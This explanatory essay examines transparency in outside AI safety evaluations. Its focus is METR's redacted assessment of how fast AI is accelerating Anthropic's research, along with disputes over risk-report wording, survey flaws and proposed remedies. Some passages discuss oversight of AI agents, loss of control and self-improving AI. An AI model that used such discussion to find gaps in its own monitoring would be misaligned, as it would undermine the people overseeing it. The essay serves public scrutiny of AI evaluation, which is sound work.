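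Standard forms would save reviewers time and make their reports easier to compare. The US government's testing institute has published a template for reporting evaluations. But ISED's post warns that overly rigid requirements can encourage gaming, and a developer could meet every requirement on a form while keeping reviewers away from anything it doesn't mention.

Disclosure can also make the more open developers look worse. A developer that accepts a demanding review may end up with a public list of refusals and redactions, while one that turns every reviewer away has no such list. Evaluators could correct this by publicly naming the developers that declined, but they may want to work with those developers later.

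## What process transparency leaves unchecked

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help to build better models, progress could accelerate faster than regulators or outside reviewers can respond. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access, and METR explained its methods in detail, but the public can't see most of the key evidence, so readers can't check much of the assessment.

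### METR's estimate

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly six person-months of work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. The team did not test Anthropic's unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try them.

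Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, so progress on open-ended work may be slower.

The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But this interval allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9, and METR thought most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's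 earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People who can set up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

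### What the table of redactions reveals

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR's table lists three main kinds of redacted material: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The table helps readers see which conclusions need the most trust. The benchmark trend is public, so other researchers can argue about how METR analysed it. Readers who accept that progress has doubled have much less public evidence on whether it will double again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to have found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

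The table doesn't show which way the redacted evidence pointed. The public benchmark figure of 1.9 is almost the same as METR's overall estimate, so the redacted evidence might have confirmed it, or some might have suggested a higher figure and some a lower one. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting at a stronger case than it was allowed to make. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. Publishing everything might have led to more disagreement.

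METR also disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to let it check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but dropped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and this pressure applies to its own description of the redactions.

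### A factor of two, in public and in private

Alongside the assessment, METR published its review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but questioned whether the company was still below its early-warning threshold.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and when AI, rather than extra computing power or some other input, is plausibly the cause.

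In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that an early indicator in the private version implied progress 1.97 times as fast as before. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

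The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the gap was much smaller than the uncertainty, and a reader could easily have concluded that Anthropic was well below the threshold. A list of who paid for the report and who reviewed it would not have corrected this impression. Readers eventually found out, in November, because METR had seen both versions and Anthropic, which could have redacted the comparison, left it in.

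By then Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Cotra concluded from the public version that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold.

The baseline might explain some of this disagreement. METR compared current progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's progress may have been slow. If the company's fastest earlier rate was 20% higher than its rate in that period, METR's factor of 2 would become about 1.7 under the policy. Outsiders can at least debate this because METR published its baseline.

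### Why a redaction can be uninformative

A redaction may be only weak evidence that the hidden material is unfavourable to the developer, even if the developer redacts everything unfavourable. Suppose a reviewer has 100 pieces of evidence, 50 favourable to the developer and 50 unfavourable. The developer redacts all 50 unfavourable pieces and, for confidentiality, 40 of the favourable ones. The chance that a given redaction hides something unfavourable is then 50 in 90, or about 56%, which is only slightly higher than the 50% chance for any piece of evidence before redaction.

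If the developer redacts only 10% of the favourable evidence, the chance that a redaction hides bad news is 50 in 55, or about 91%. The developer hides all the bad news in both cases, but readers are much less likely to notice when it also has many real secrets, as frontier developers do.

This is why it helps to know what kind of evidence is missing. Estimates of algorithmic progress would be useful to any competitor, so a developer would probably redact them whatever they showed. Redacting a complaint about a rushed safety test would be more suspicious, because the complaint is less likely to contain a trade secret. The check that Anthropic dropped is harder to interpret. Competitors would like to know how the company uses its computing power, but the company would also be embarrassed if only a small share went to safety.

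In Anthropic's case, it isn't clear which evidence was unfavourable. Rapid acceleration is alarming, but Chan and Huamani report that the company was preparing for what could be the largest stock market flotation ever, and investors might welcome signs of rapid progress. Anthropic also let METR publish its doubts about the warning threshold, so the company evidently did not remove everything that might embarrass it.

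### The case for publishing the evidence

In a September essay, Cotra argues that outside investigators should behave more like scientists than auditors, forming hypotheses about how people might lose control of AI, looking for ways to test them and publishing what they find. Cotra thinks it is too early to agree on safety standards, because people don't yet share an understanding of the current risk or of what companies are doing about it.

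Publishing evidence would help companies learn from each other. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so they read each other's papers and risk reports. These rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a method and see whether it works.

It would also bring in scientists who don't work for developers. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less from faster progress than a developer's employees would, so they would probably accept more delay for safety. They could also check the evaluators' work.

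Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

Cotra and McCandlish could each be right about a different kind of evidence. If Anthropic published how it monitors its AI agents, other companies could use the information mostly to become safer, but if it published which uses of AI had most improved its training, they could use that mostly to speed up. Evidence about acceleration is especially hard to publish because a convincing explanation of why research has sped up is also partly a guide to speeding it up.

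Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast has a reason to accept this argument, even if they don't care about Anthropic's profits. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction.

Publication could also help attackers, for example by revealing gaps in a company's monitoring. Privacy is a smaller problem, but with only about fifteen interviews, a manager might recognise who had criticised a particular training run. METR could usually protect that person by describing the criticism in general terms. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make complete transparency impossible, but treats it as a goal.

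### What the reviewer never sees

A table of redactions covers only what the developer showed the reviewer, so a report with no redactions can still leave out a great deal. METR could ask Anthropic for more, and Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR could not ask for a document it didn't know existed.

One example is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, but the company's argument relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have kept them private.

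The main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first given answers that implied a higher risk, so the company followed up with them. An outsider might think this process was careful.

METR found serious problems with the survey. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50%", so the result would have looked equally unanimous if all 16 had put the chance at 40%. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could have nudged them towards reassuring answers. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of these conversations. It also learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

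METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of its own tests and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. Outsiders could also consider this public experience. They had no such experience of the unreleased models in the November assessment, so they had to rely much more on METR.

### Authority without evidence

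The November assessment was influential even though much of it was missing. Five days after it came out, forecasters at the AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Assuming nobody deliberately slowed down, all of them now expected AI to become good enough by some point in 2027 that a company would rather fire its human researchers than do without it. The most bullish of them had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

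The forecasters based the change on METR's estimates that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Together these imply that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power of 0.8). The forecasters said this held only if METR was right, and METR had described the 80% as a guess. It is reasonable to take that guess seriously, because METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data, but few readers could have said what would make the figure 50% instead.

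METR earned some of this trust by being open about its conflicts, its uncertainty and the redactions. A weaker evaluator could also list its interviews, disclose a conflict and add a table of redactions, and its report would look much like METR's even if it had asked poor questions or misunderstood the answers. Readers would need to see some of the evidence, or hear from someone else who had, to tell the two reports apart.

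Disclosing a serious finding also doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, and points to voluntary steps it has taken and to its chief executive's proposal for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Both may be useful, but the company decides how far the voluntary steps go.

### Partial remedies

A second reviewer could read the unredacted report in confidence and state publicly whether it agreed with METR. This would be useful for a judgement that divided METR's own team. If there were a 20% chance that METR had misread the hidden evidence, and the second reviewer would catch 60% of such mistakes, the chance of an uncorrected mistake would fall to 8%. If the second reviewer shared METR's assumptions and caught only 20% of the mistakes, the chance would fall only to 16%.

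METR already did something similar in March, when it reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and gave the public a synopsis of the redactions. But every additional reader is another possible source of leaks, and METR has had near misses with attackers this year.

An arbitrator could decide whether each redaction was justified. In the earlier example with many secrets, the public sees 10 favourable pieces of evidence and no unfavourable ones. Suppose unfavourable evidence is as likely as favourable evidence to be genuinely confidential, and the arbitrator allows redactions only for that reason. The public would then see 10 of each, which is still only a fifth of the evidence but no longer a biased sample. The arbitrator could also let a developer replace an exact figure with a range. As with arbitration over access, it would be hard to find qualified people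 who don't work for developers.

Developers could also agree to publish the redacted evidence later, once competitors had probably discovered the same methods. If the pace of progress has doubled, an 18-month delay would cover three years of progress at the old rate, so the evidence would come too late for decisions about current models. It would still let other researchers check METR's judgement, and a reviewer who expects that check has a reason to be careful now. The contract would need to fix the publication date, because a developer could otherwise keep finding reasons to postpone it.

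Combining evidence from several companies would hide some of each company's secrets. METR (2025) planned to merge assessments of individual developers into public assessments of the whole industry, and its pilot with four companies was a step in this direction. Averages give less protection with so few companies. If four developers had an average acceleration of 2, one whose own figure was 1.7 could work out that the other three averaged 2.1. That might be harmless, but an average of a more technical measure could reveal more. Merging also makes it harder for the public to see which company has a problem.

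Giving the full evidence to a regulator is the most promising remedy if the regulator can act on it. In Britain, where disclosure is voluntary, Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to the government's AI Security Institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked the company for METR's unredacted report.

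Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, gave the same reason for the refusal as for the redactions. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

In a reply under the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for withholding the material from the public, but argued that this did not stop Anthropic from showing it to a parliamentary committee. That seems right, because the risk of helping competitors is a much weaker reason to refuse people who promise not to publish. Anthropic could still reasonably worry about leaks, and the committee would probably need technical advisers to understand the material.

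Byrne's letter mentions no penalty for refusing. Mowshowitz would like the US Congress to subpoena the full report and whatever else Anthropic knows. A subpoena would legally require Anthropic to answer, but Congress would then have to decide what to do about the findings.
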